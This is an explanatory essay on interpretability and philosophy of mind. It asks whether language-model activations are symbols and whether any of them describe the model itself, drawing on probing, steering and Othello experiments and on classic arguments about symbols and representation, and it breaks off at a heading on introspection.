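# Internal Representations in Learned Models: Symbols and Self-Description

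## Numbers inside a model and the two questions they raise

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that it multiplies and adds with. The network then uses these weights to turn each new input into a series of intermediate numbers, and finally into a prediction. Nobody decided in advance what the intermediate numbers should stand for, but many of them correspond to things people recognise, such as the language of a passage or the state of a game board. Researchers found this through interpretability, the field that studies what trained networks compute internally.

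These numbers raise two questions. The first is whether they are symbols, with parts, structure and meaning, or only quantities that correlate with something. The second is whether any of them describe the model itself rather than the text it is processing. Loose talk about what a model "knows" confuses the two questions. Separating them requires some understanding of what the numbers are and how researchers interpret them.

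### From text to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) mentions that "Harvard" is a single token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without one. The model then looks up a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, for each token.

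*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens next. Each position in the text has a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's vector and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that in "Le chat dort" the vector at "chat" can come to include information about the "Le" before it. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Both parts compute something from the current vector and add the result back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything the earlier layers have added, although a later layer can cancel a contribution by adding its negative. After the last layer, an "unembedding" matrix turns the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and a standard formula, the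 softmax, turns the scores into probabilities.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and one position while processing an input. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is little reason to expect any single entry of the stream, such as number 512, to mean anything by itself.

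The individual units inside the MLP layers, the neurons, are better candidates, but many of them respond to a jumble. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their remedy is to look for directions instead, and to write an activation **x** as a weighted sum:

**x** ≈ **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …

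Here **b** is a constant vector, each **d** is a direction, and each f measures how strongly that direction is active on the current input. A direction that corresponds to a recognisable property or concept is called a feature. Most of the f's are zero for any given input, which lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. This is called superposition. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact, though finding similar features in different models inclined them towards the first view.

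The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which several models lay out the days of the week, which no single direction can capture. The weak version is hard to refute because any failed case can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. In a model trained on move records of the board game Othello, a linear classifier reached only 62–75% accuracy at distinguishing black discs from white ones, but 99% at distinguishing "my"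 discs from "yours".

### One concept in two dimensions

Suppose a model whose activations have just two entries, and suppose it processes texts about cats or dogs in English or French.

| Text | Activation | Probe score | Lens score, "the" | Lens score, "le" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, dogs | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| English, cats | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| French, dogs | (3, 2) | 2 | 3 | 6 |
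| French, cats | (4, 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Going from English to French moves the activation by (1, 2), whatever the topic. This displacement is the French direction, and researchers can find it by subtracting the average English activation from the average French one.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off activations. In this case it can use the weights (0, 1), so its score is just the second entry, and it classifies a text as French when the score exceeds 1.

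Steering means adding a vector to the activation while the model runs, to change what the model does. Adding (1, 2) to the activation for English text about cats gives (4, 2), the same activation as French text about cats. Adding the probe's direction, scaled up to (0, 2), gives (3, 2) instead. The probe then classifies the activation as French, as intended, but the topic has changed to dogs.

So the best direction for reading a concept isn't necessarily the right one for writing it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the mathematical reason. A probe and a displacement are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If we multiply the second coordinate in the table by ten, the French displacement becomes (1, 20), but the probe has to shrink to (0, 0.1) to return the same scores.

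The discrepancy also appears in real models. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for changing a model's output language across 32 languages, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct identify a text's language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. Yet steering along the probes' directions averaged only 48.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines getting the language right with staying relevant to the question. Steering by difference of averages scored 84.5. The gap was small for French (89.7 against 96.4) and large for Greek (9.0 against 88.4).

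The logit lens, the last of the basic tools, applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one, to see which words it makes most likely. If the toy model's unembedding has weights (1, 0) for "the" and (0, 3) for "le", French text about cats gets scores of 4 and 6, which the softmax turns into a probability of about 88% for "le". The lens can mislead because it assumes that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one. If an earlier layer kept its two entries in the opposite order, English text about cats would have the activation (0, 3) there, and the lens would give "le" a probability of nearly 100%.

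### Present and used

A successful probe establishes that information is present in an activation. Lee and colleagues define a feature as linearly represented at a layer if, for some weights *W* and offset *b*, *W***x** + *b* predicts the feature from the activation **x** within a set tolerance, on average over the dataset. This definition does not depend on what the rest of the network does with **x**. The information might be what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls "leftover", a by-product of earlier processing that no later step uses. To show that the network uses the information, one has to intervene by editing the activation and checking whether the output changes as it would have if the feature itself had been different.

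Information can be present in a model, in the sense that a probe can decode it, without the model using it. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials on which a model had chosen the wrong answer from about fifty candidates, and trained a probe on the final layer's activations. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer 73.9% of the time. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested relations between a concept and the category above it. Llama 3.1 8B scored fairly well on both decoding and intervention. In Qwen3 14B, the relation could often be decoded, but intervening on the directions that carried it had only a weak effect on the model's output.

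Interventions also need care. A positive result is only as reliable as the edit, as the cat that turned into a dog shows. A null result can occur because other parts of the model do the same job. Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that respond almost only to French text, and tested them by fixing their values at zero. This raised the prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The larger model's other half a million neurons probably compensate for the loss, so the small effect doesn't show that the model makes little use of the language of its input.

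The logit lens is best thought of as a probe whose weights come from the model's own output stage, but it can still disagree with other probes about the same activation. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) gave models questions in ten non-English languages and tested which language the intermediate activations were "in". The plain logit lens put much more probability on English than did a method that compares each activation with typical activations for each language. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent fact to check against, so they could not say which answer was closer to what the model computes, and the claim that the model "thinks in English" may partly reflect the lens.

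### Four claims about a French sentence

Let a model read "Le chat dort sur le canapé." Someone who looks inside it might make any of four claims:

1. Some state of the model carries the information that the text is French.
2. Some state represents the text as French, and the rest of the model uses it that way.
3. Some state represents that the model is now representing French.
4. The model says that it is representing French.

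Each sounds like a small step from the one before, yet none follows from its predecessor.

A state can carry information about a text without representing it. The token "Le" carries information about whether the text is French before any layer has processed it, and so does the ink on a printed page. To represent the text as French, a state must also be able to get the text wrong, which requires the rest of the system to treat the state as standing for French. One of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied fires on French text, but also on French names in text that is not French. If the neuron is only a correlate of French-looking tokens, firing on the name in an English sentence about François Truffaut is not a mistake. If later layers treat its firing as meaning "this is French text", the neuron has misrepresented the sentence.

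The Truffaut sentence also shows why representing French is not enough to represent that one does so. Suppose the model had a further state with the content "a state of mine now represents French". On the Truffaut sentence, this further state would be correct while the state it is about would be mistaken, so the two must differ in content. The further state is a second-order representation, which represents another state of the system, whereas a first-order representation concerns the input, the task or the world. A model can use a first-order state without having a second-order one. To prefer "le" to "the", it has to represent the language of the text, but it does not have to represent that it has done so. If later layers represented the French state merely by responding to it, every network with two layers would represent itself, and the claim that a model does so would be uninteresting.

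Finally, any state can exist without reaching the output. Nobody may have asked about it, or it may feed computations that don't lead to a verbal report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows how separate the computations behind verbal reports can be from others, using an experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model read a passage in Spanish, followed by a question or an instruction. While it processed the question or instruction, the experimenters replaced the component of its activations linked to the word "Spanish" with the one linked to "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted among the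 Spanish ones. The pattern held across eight passages.

The experiment concerns only first-order states. "The passage is in French" is a statement about the passage, so the result is not evidence about the model's self-knowledge. The result does show that the state behind a model's answer about a language can differ from the states that govern its writing in that language, so a state the model uses in one task may not be available for report.

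The inference also fails in the other direction. A model can produce the sentence "I am representing French" because its input is in French and its training data contain many descriptions of how language models work. A person who had read the same text could write the same sentence about the model. Researchers have borrowed the clinical term confabulation for a self-report that sounds right but does not come from the state it describes.

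### Symbolic or numerical, world or model

The first question is whether some of a neural network's numerical states are also symbols, meaning reusable states that combine with others by rule, affect processing through their form, and stand for something. The fact that they are numerical doesn't settle this, because every state of a computer running a formal logic program is numerical too. A single French direction that is either active or inactive gives no sign of being a symbol. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) show in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that simply adding directions cannot capture word order. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). But "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. A network that distinguishes them must also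 record which word occupies which position.

The other question is about a state's content, which is what the state represents and can therefore misrepresent. The French state is about a text, while a state with the content "a state of mine now represents French" would be about the model.

The answer to one question does not constrain the answer to the other. A state that records cats as the chasers and dogs as the chased has parts and an arrangement, but it is entirely about a sentence. A single number that stood for the reliability of the model's current answer would be about the model but have no parts. A state could also have both properties, if it combined a component for "language I am now representing" with one for "French", or neither, like the plain French direction. So showing that a model encodes sentences in structured form does not establish whether it represents anything about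 itself, and a model's accurate report on its own condition might rest on a single unstructured quantity.

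## What would make a numerical state a symbol

Ordinary computers store symbols as numbers, so the objection that a neural network's activations are "just numbers" does not show that they aren't symbols. A text file stores the letter A as the number 65, which the hardware stores as eight bits, each a voltage or a charge. In one common family of chips, an input below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and an input above 2 volts counts as 1. The voltages amount to a letter because of how the machine treats them. Its circuits respond to 2.4 volts and 3.1 volts in the same way, and its programs can copy the pattern of bits, compare it with other patterns and combine them into words.

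Any claim about whether a system uses symbols has to specify a level of description. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), illustrated this with the VAX, a computer of the period. At one level, a VAX is a network in which excitation spreads and flips threshold-like elements, which is also a fair description of a brain. At the level where it handles representations, it is a conventional machine that stores and moves symbols.

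The chips that run a language model are digital, so their bit patterns are symbols, but those patterns stand for numbers such as 0.37 rather than for cats or French. Digital hardware is therefore not enough to show that the model has symbols for such things. Whether the numbers together form symbols at a higher level is still an open question.

### Newell and Simon's definition

Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976) gives the classic account of what a symbol requires. It defines a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols, which are physical patterns, and expressions, which are symbols in some physical relation, such as being next to each other. The system also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the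 object. The system interprets an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

Newell and Simon added five requirements:

- A symbol can designate any expression whatever.
- For every process the machine is capable of, some expression designates it.
- The machine has processes for creating any expression and for changing it in arbitrary ways.
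- Expressions persist until something changes or deletes them.
- The machine can hold an essentially unlimited number of them.

A transformer meets some parts of this definition better than others. Its residual stream is a poor store because any layer can add to or cancel what earlier layers wrote. The text the model writes is a much better store because the words stay fixed and the model can go back to them. There is also some evidence that a network can meet the interpretation requirement, which might seem the hardest. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) describes "function vectors", which researchers extract from a model's activations while it works through a few examples of a task. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" in a new context makes the model produce antonyms, although the text contains no request for them. An activation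 that triggers a procedure in this way comes close to designating a process.

Newell and Simon also hypothesized that a large enough physical symbol system can be organized to act with general intelligence and, conversely, that analysis will show any generally intelligent system to be a physical symbol system. They presented this as an empirical claim. Language models are a possible counterexample, because people built them without designing any symbols into their activations. If such a model counts as generally intelligent, then either the hypothesis is wrong or training produced a symbol system inside the model. We can't determine which from the model's performance, so we have to examine its internals.

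### Parts, wholes and systematic thought

Fodor and Pylyshyn described more exactly what to look for. They were criticizing connectionism, which proposed neural networks as models of the human mind. Connectionists and their "classical" opponents agreed that the mind has internal states that represent things, but disagreed about how those states relate to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that in the networks of the time, one representation could activate another but could not be part of another.

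They illustrated this with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The network has a node labelled "A&B", with a connection that excites a node labelled "A". The classical machine writes expressions on a tape and follows a rule that whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The expression "A&B" on the tape contains an "A", but the node labelled "A&B" has no such part, because its label is only there for people reading the diagram. Swapping the labels therefore doesn't affect how the network runs, whereas changing the expression on the tape changes what the classical machine does. The classical machine's rule also handles "C&D", while the network needs another pair of nodes for it.

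A classical symbol system must meet two conditions. First, its complex representations must have constituents that are present whenever the whole is present, and these constituents and their arrangement must determine the meaning of the whole. Second, the processes that operate on a representation must be sensitive to its structure, meaning that the physical counterparts of the constituents and their relations cause what happens next.

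Fodor and Pylyshyn's main reason for thinking that minds meet these conditions is systematicity. English speakers who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This makes sense if sentences have parts, because anyone who can combine "John", "loves" and "the girl" in one order can combine them in another. Someone who had memorized a phrase book might understand only one of the two sentences, because each phrase is a separate item. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic in the same way, so thoughts must have parts too. They added that the same is probably true of animals, since it would be strange to find one that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn to pick the reverse.

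However, the argument has a gap, because constituent structure permits systematicity but does not guarantee it. A programmer could write a classical program whose grammar allows "John" only as a subject, and it would accept "John loves the girl" but reject "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation works because they also assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to one category, whose members can all fill either position. A systematic system therefore needs both constituents and something that makes it treat positions alike.

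Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument against a simpler alternative is stronger. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by activating three features: John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. This distinguishes the sentence from "Mary loves John" without requiring the features to have parts. But "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" would then activate the same six features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as subject-of-loving-Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would soon need about as many features as there are sentences. They cite an estimate that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. The problem is still relevant to attempts to describe language models as collections of features. McCoy and colleagues think models are unlikely to use separate concepts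 such as cats-as-subject, partly because every pairing of a word with a position would need its own entry.

According to these arguments, connectionists face a dilemma: networks without structured representations cannot explain systematic thought, but networks that have them merely implement a classical system, as transistors implement a VAX computer, and add nothing new to our understanding of cognition. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had made many attempts at structured representation, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

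The dilemma is much less threatening when the question is whether a network's states are symbols. "Merely implementing" a classical system was a problem for connectionists because they were offering a rival theory of the mind, but a language model that implements a symbol system does have symbols.

### Parts that have to be recovered

Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, answered that networks can represent structures without containing their elements as literal pieces. In his tensor product representations, the network multiplies a vector for each element by a vector for its position and adds up the results. The vector for "John" contributes to the total, but no group of units has to represent only "John".

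The philosopher Tim van Gelder gave the general form of this reply in 1990, when he distinguished concatenative from functional compositionality. In a concatenative code, such as writing, the parts physically appear within the whole. A functionally compositional code has general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering them, whether or not the parts appear in the whole.

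A small example, adapted from one that McCoy and colleagues use, shows the difference. Let the letters A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and write a pair of letters as two numbers in order. CA is then (3, 1) and AC is (1, 3), which is a concatenative code. Now replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference:

| Pair | Concatenated | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| CA | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
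| AC | (1, 3) | (4, −2) |
| BA | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |

In the last column, no single entry stands for a letter. The 4 is the same for CA and AC, and the 3 in the code for BA does not mean C. Yet both letters are easy to recover for any pair, since half the sum of the two entries gives the first letter and half their difference gives the second. A process can also use the arrangement without recovering the letters. For example, it can reverse a pair by flipping the sign of the second entry, which turns (4, 2) into (4, −2). This works for every pair, including pairs that nobody tried when choosing the operation.

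Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this kind of answer in a 1990 reply to Smolensky. They argued that a classical constituent can cause things because it is present whenever the whole is. A constituent that someone could compute from the whole, but nothing in the machine has computed, can't cause anything. In the example, the 4 and the 2 have effects, but C has none.

This objection has little force for a residual stream, whose coordinates are largely arbitrary. We can rotate the stream, along with the matrices around it, without changing what the model does. Replacing (3, 1) with (4, 2) is such a rotation, apart from a change of scale. If only the model that uses (3, 1) really contains a C, then two models can compute the same thing in the same steps, yet one has the symbol and the other doesn't, just because we chose different axes. The objection is more serious for the neurons in an MLP,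 where the coordinates matter because each neuron applies its own nonlinear function.

A better criticism of van Gelder's idea is that parts are too easy to recover. If each of a thousand sentences has a random serial number, a lookup table can recover the words perfectly, although the numbers have no structure. The table is useless for sentence 1,001, which is why van Gelder's requirement that the recovery procedure be "general" matters. A convincing case needs a procedure that works for combinations not used to find it, and evidence that the model relies on the arrangement. With those two additions, van Gelder's distinction shows that a representation can have structure without literal parts, and tensor products are one way to build it. Whether trained models have such structure is an empirical question.

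Smolensky also denied that such a network would merely implement a classical system. He held that the symbolic description of a network, like Newtonian mechanics, is accurate over a wide range but only approximately true, while the exact laws concern the vectors. But Fodor and Pylyshyn can accommodate approximation, because they hold that behavior always reflects an interaction between the rules and the medium that carries them out. A classical system could therefore also show forgetting, noise and gradual breakdown.

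A pattern of errors predictable from the vectors but not from the symbols would favor Smolensky. Suppose a model mixes up who chased whom more often in sentences about cats and dogs than in sentences about cats and lawyers, and the mix-ups become more frequent as the vectors for the two words get closer. A rule that refers only to "subject" and "object" gives no reason to expect this.

The answer may also vary within a single model. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that we should allow for networks with several kinds of representation in several formats. A model might represent who did what to whom in a sentence in a structured way, and the sentence's tone as a simple quantity.

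### What the symbols are about

The conditions so far concern only form. John Searle used a 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese room, to argue that manipulating symbols by their form never produces meaning by itself. A man who reads no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following instructions that refer only to the shapes of the characters. His answers make sense to the people outside the room, but he has no idea what they mean. The characters are discrete and reusable, and the instructions depend on how they are arranged, so the room could satisfy every formal condition that Fodor and Pylyshyn set.

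His critics replied that the man is only one component, and that the room as a whole might understand Chinese. That dispute about understanding remains unresolved, but we don't need to settle it to ask the narrower question of what makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another, or for anything at all, without a person outside to interpret it.

In 1990, Stevan Harnad called a version of this the symbol grounding problem. A person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary would find characters defined only by other characters. Harnad proposed grounding some basic symbols in a learned ability to recognize things by perception, and letting other symbols get their meaning from these. For example, someone who can recognize horses and stripes can learn what "zebra" means from a description.

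For a model that has only processed text, how serious this problem is depends on what the state is supposed to be about. A state about cats connects to cats only through what people have written about them. The connection is more direct for a state about whether a passage is in French, because the passage itself is in the input.

A state can be in contact with a thing without representing it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes Fred Dretske's theory of information, in which a state carries the information that *p* only if, given suitable background conditions, the probability of *p* given the state is 1. A state therefore can't carry the information that *p* when *p* is false, whereas a representation can be false.

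*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) uses function to distinguish representing something from merely carrying information about it. A rock in the sun and a thermometer both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of showing it, and so only the thermometer can show it incorrectly.

The thermometer got its function from its maker. For states that nobody designed, Dretske looked to evolution and learning: a state has the function of indicating something if it came to control behavior because it indicated that thing. His best-known example is a bacterium containing tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull it towards magnetic north and so downwards, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to it. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. It's hard to say whether the magnets misrepresented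 anything, because that depends on what they represent. If they represent the direction of oxygen-free water, they were wrong, but if they represent the direction of the local magnetic field, they were right.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea combines history with present use. On his account, many representations are internal states that have an exploitable relation to the world, such as a correlation, and that take part in internal processes which help the system perform a task. The history is one of natural selection or learning, which explains why such systems exist. The account extends naturally to neural networks, since training keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. If an activation correlates with French, and training reduced error because later layers used that correlation to predict French words, then the activation has both the history and the use.

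If someone typed in random weights and happened to produce an exact copy of a trained model, the states of the two models would have the same use but different histories. They would have the same content on an account based on current use, but only the trained model's states would have content on an account that requires a history of selection. Experiments on activations cannot settle which account is right, because both models would produce the same results.

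### Three conditions and a game board

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned these ideas into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can in principle misrepresent the property. The model trained on Othello games illustrates what meeting these conditions involves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), it is a transformer with 25 million parameters. Nobody gave it the rules, but more than 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

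Harding's test for information is a successful probe. Information here means a reduction in uncertainty about a property. If a square is equally likely to be mine, yours or empty, there are about 1.58 bits of uncertainty about it. The probe's average loss (its cross-entropy, measured in bits) is an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains given the activation, so a loss of 0.1 bits would guarantee that the activation carries at least 1.48 bits of information about the square.

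The original probes that recovered the whole board from the model's activations were nonlinear, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such a probe may itself have computed the board. This is plausible because the board follows from the list of moves. Linear probes that tell "my" discs from "yours" are much less likely to have done so.

Harding proposes testing for use with an edit that makes the property harder to read from the activation while leaving other properties alone. If the model then performs worse, it was using the information. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), the original Othello study, went further by replacing one value with another. It changed the activations until the probe's reading of the board differed in exactly one square. The model's predicted moves were then legal on the edited board. Keeping the other squares fixed matters because an edit that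 scrambled the whole board could also have changed the moves.

This test can fail even when a probe succeeds. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer Othello model whose moves are legal about 95% of the time. A linear probe can read the board from its activations roughly as well as from the first layer of larger models. But editing the board along the probe's directions did not have the expected effect on the model's moves, so it seems to produce them in some other way. A four-layer model did use its internal board to produce moves.

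The third condition is that a representation can be wrong. Harding's example is a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. One explanation is that the model has misrepresented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, one would edit the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaving everything else unchanged. If the explanation is right, the model's judgment should improve.

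The Othello edits ran this procedure in reverse. They introduced a mistake about one square, and the model's moves went wrong in the way the mistake would predict. This is good evidence that the state can misrepresent the board, but not that such misrepresentation explains the illegal moves the model makes without edits. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) examined naturally occurring errors in a different kind of network, a recurrent language model, by studying how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. When the model got the verb form wrong, probes showed where its information about singular and plural had become corrupted. Using the correct grammatical number to adjust the model's states as it processed difficult sentences made it much more accurate.

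*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts nearly the same requirements for information and use but omits the condition that a state can misrepresent, because misrepresentation explains nothing by itself and is not needed to identify a representation. Error is still useful for deciding what a state is about. The Othello state, for example, might represent which moves are legal rather than where the discs are, since changing a disc often changes both. The bacterium raised the same problem, and Harding allows that content can be genuinely indeterminate when experimenters cannot vary two properties separately. In Othello they often can, because many discs make no difference to the next move. The probes recover those discs too, which would not be possible from a bare list of legal moves. A full test would edit such a disc and look for an effect later in the game.

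### The problem and the mechanism

A symbolic description of a machine can be accurate even if the machine contains no symbols. If someone pours two liters of water into an empty jug and then another three, the jug holds five. Arithmetic explains why, but the jug contains no numerals and follows no rule for adding them.

Griffiths and colleagues argue that something similar may be true of neural networks, and of people. They use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level describes the problem a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level describes the representations and processes the system uses, and the implementation level describes how physical parts carry them out. Logic, for example, could describe the problem that good reasoning solves, or it could be a hypothesis about the steps a reasoner takes. Griffiths and colleagues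 think that symbolic systems are often the right description at the computational level, while the algorithm may be closer to an ordinary neural network that approximates them.

The argument starts with three abilities that psychologists took as evidence that people think in symbols: combining familiar elements in new ways, producing an open-ended range of new structures, and learning from few examples. Neural networks now show versions of all three. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Neither networks nor people are perfectly systematic. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can alter a model's response, and in both people and models, beliefs about the world distort judgments of whether an argument is valid.

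This undermines the inference from symbolic behavior to symbolic mechanism, on which the systematicity argument depends, but it does not show that the mechanism lacks symbols. The networks learned from language, code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems, and a network could approximate such a system by building something like it internally. Griffiths and colleagues accept this possibility and say that evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level will have to come from new sources, including a better understanding of how networks work inside. R. Thomas McCoy, one of Griffiths's coauthors, is also the lead author of the 2026 work that looks for tensor products in language models, so the two positions are compatible.

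Othello illustrates how the levels interact. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models, each trained on the game, learned very similar board features. The similarity probably comes from the problem, since different models were trained on the same game. But the edited boards show that at least one model uses an internal board to guide its moves, which is a fact about the algorithm.

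### Five separable criteria

The debate yields five properties that a state can have or lack independently. Few accounts require all five. Harding's conditions, for example, are about content and do not require a state to have parts.

| Criterion | A state meets it if | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Discreteness | small variations in it make no difference to later processing, but switching to another value makes a definite one | a running estimate of confidence, where every small change shifts the output a little |
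| Reuse | the same element has the same state wherever it occurs, or states related by one general rule | unrelated states for "cats" as subject and "cats" as object |
| Binding | it records which element occupies which position | a plain sum of word vectors, which is the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" |
| Structure-sensitive use | later processing depends on the arrangement, in a way that extends to new combinations | a structure that a probe can decode but that no later layer acts on |
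| Content | it stands for something that it can get wrong | the temperature of a rock in the sun |

There is good reason to say that the model's representation of the Othello board has content, since the model uses it and an edit can make it wrong. The case for the other properties is weaker. The board has 64 squares with three possible values each, so 192 separate features, such as "mine on D3" and "empty on F5", would be enough to record any position. The probe results don't require "mine on D3" and "mine on E6" to share a component. A scheme without shared components, like the one with separate features for John-as-subject and Mary-as-object, would work on a board of fixed size.

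## What would make a state a description of the system that has it

The Othello model's board state has content about the game because later layers use it to choose moves and because an edit can make it wrong. To describe the model itself, a state would have to be about one of the model's own states and be capable of misrepresenting it.

A state can easily depend on another state without describing it. Old thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms and switches off the heating. The bending explains everything the strip does, so calling the strip a representation of the temperature adds nothing to the explanation. The philosopher William Ramsey argued that calling something a representation should explain more than calling it a reliable cause does, a requirement he named the job description challenge. The same requirement applies inside a neural network, where almost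 every activation varies with some earlier one.

### The threshold alarm

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) applies this challenge to models' statements about themselves. Its example is a mechanism that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is too long.

Suppose a model's activations have two entries and a normal length of about 10, and an alarm makes the model print "My activations have been altered" whenever the length exceeds 20. If an experimenter adds (18, 24) to the activation (6, 8), the result is (24, 32), which has a length of 40, so the model prints the sentence. The sentence is true, and the alteration caused it. But a threshold on length fully explains the output, so we have no reason to think that anything in the mechanism represents an alteration.

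Suppose that an unusual prompt produces an activation of length 25 without any interference, and the model prints the sentence anyway. Or suppose that an experimenter changes (6, 8) to (8, 6), which leaves the length at 10, and the model prints nothing. The mechanism is wrong in both cases if it represents alterations, but it has worked correctly if it only responds to length.

Singh and colleagues suggest some evidence that would favor interpreting a state as a description rather than an alarm, though none of it would be conclusive. A state that means "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Later processing should use it as information about the model, for example to hedge an answer. Experimenters should also be able to separate what the state is thought to represent from the cue that usually triggers it, as the two cases above separate alteration from length.

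### A program that can read its own state

Programming languages offer a more precise version of the distinction. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith worked out how to build such a system in his doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982), which introduced 3-LISP, a reflective version of Lisp.

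Suppose a program has set x to 3 and is about to compute x + 1. An ordinary program computes 4. A 3-LISP program can first stop and obtain two data structures, one describing its environment (the current values of its variables) and one describing its continuation (what remains to be done with the result). The program can inspect both, and if it changes the entry for x to 5 and resumes, it gets 6.

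Smith emphasized that a system can be made of representations without having access to them. He wrote that we have no more reason to expect such access than to expect a camera to photograph its own shutter. When a Lisp interpreter adds 2 and 3, it handles the numeral "2" correctly, but nothing in it represents the fact that "2" stands for the number two. Finding symbols inside a language model would therefore not show that the model has any description of them.

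Having a self-description isn't enough for reflection either. Any general-purpose computer can simulate itself, but the simulation may not affect the machine running it. Smith required the system and its self-description to causally affect each other. He gave the example of a canoeist who capsizes and works out that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy. The canoeist has to remember what he was doing just before he fell in to reach this conclusion, and he has to lean differently next time to benefit from it.

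Some other features of 3-LISP are useful for thinking about models:

- A reflective program describes its state of a moment earlier, because it has to step back from a computation to describe it.
- Its description depends on a theory. 3-LISP describes itself in terms of environments, but other theories of Lisp do without them. A model that reported "a thought about bread" would be using a theory it learned from people, which would not by itself make the report false.
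- Reflection belongs to a level of description. 3-LISP ran on a PDP-10, a computer that was not itself reflective.

The analogy is limited because Smith connected 3-LISP's self-description to its workings by design, whereas training would have to build any such connection in a transformer. 3-LISP also cannot make assertions. A program can set x to 3 or test whether x is 3, but it cannot state that x is 3. And Smith thought that the symbols in existing computers referred to things only because people interpreted them that way. Reflection explains what access to one's own states would be, but we still need an account of content, such as Nicholas Shea's, to explain why one state is about another.

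### Four definitions of introspection

Researchers who ask whether language models introspect use definitions that differ greatly in what they require.

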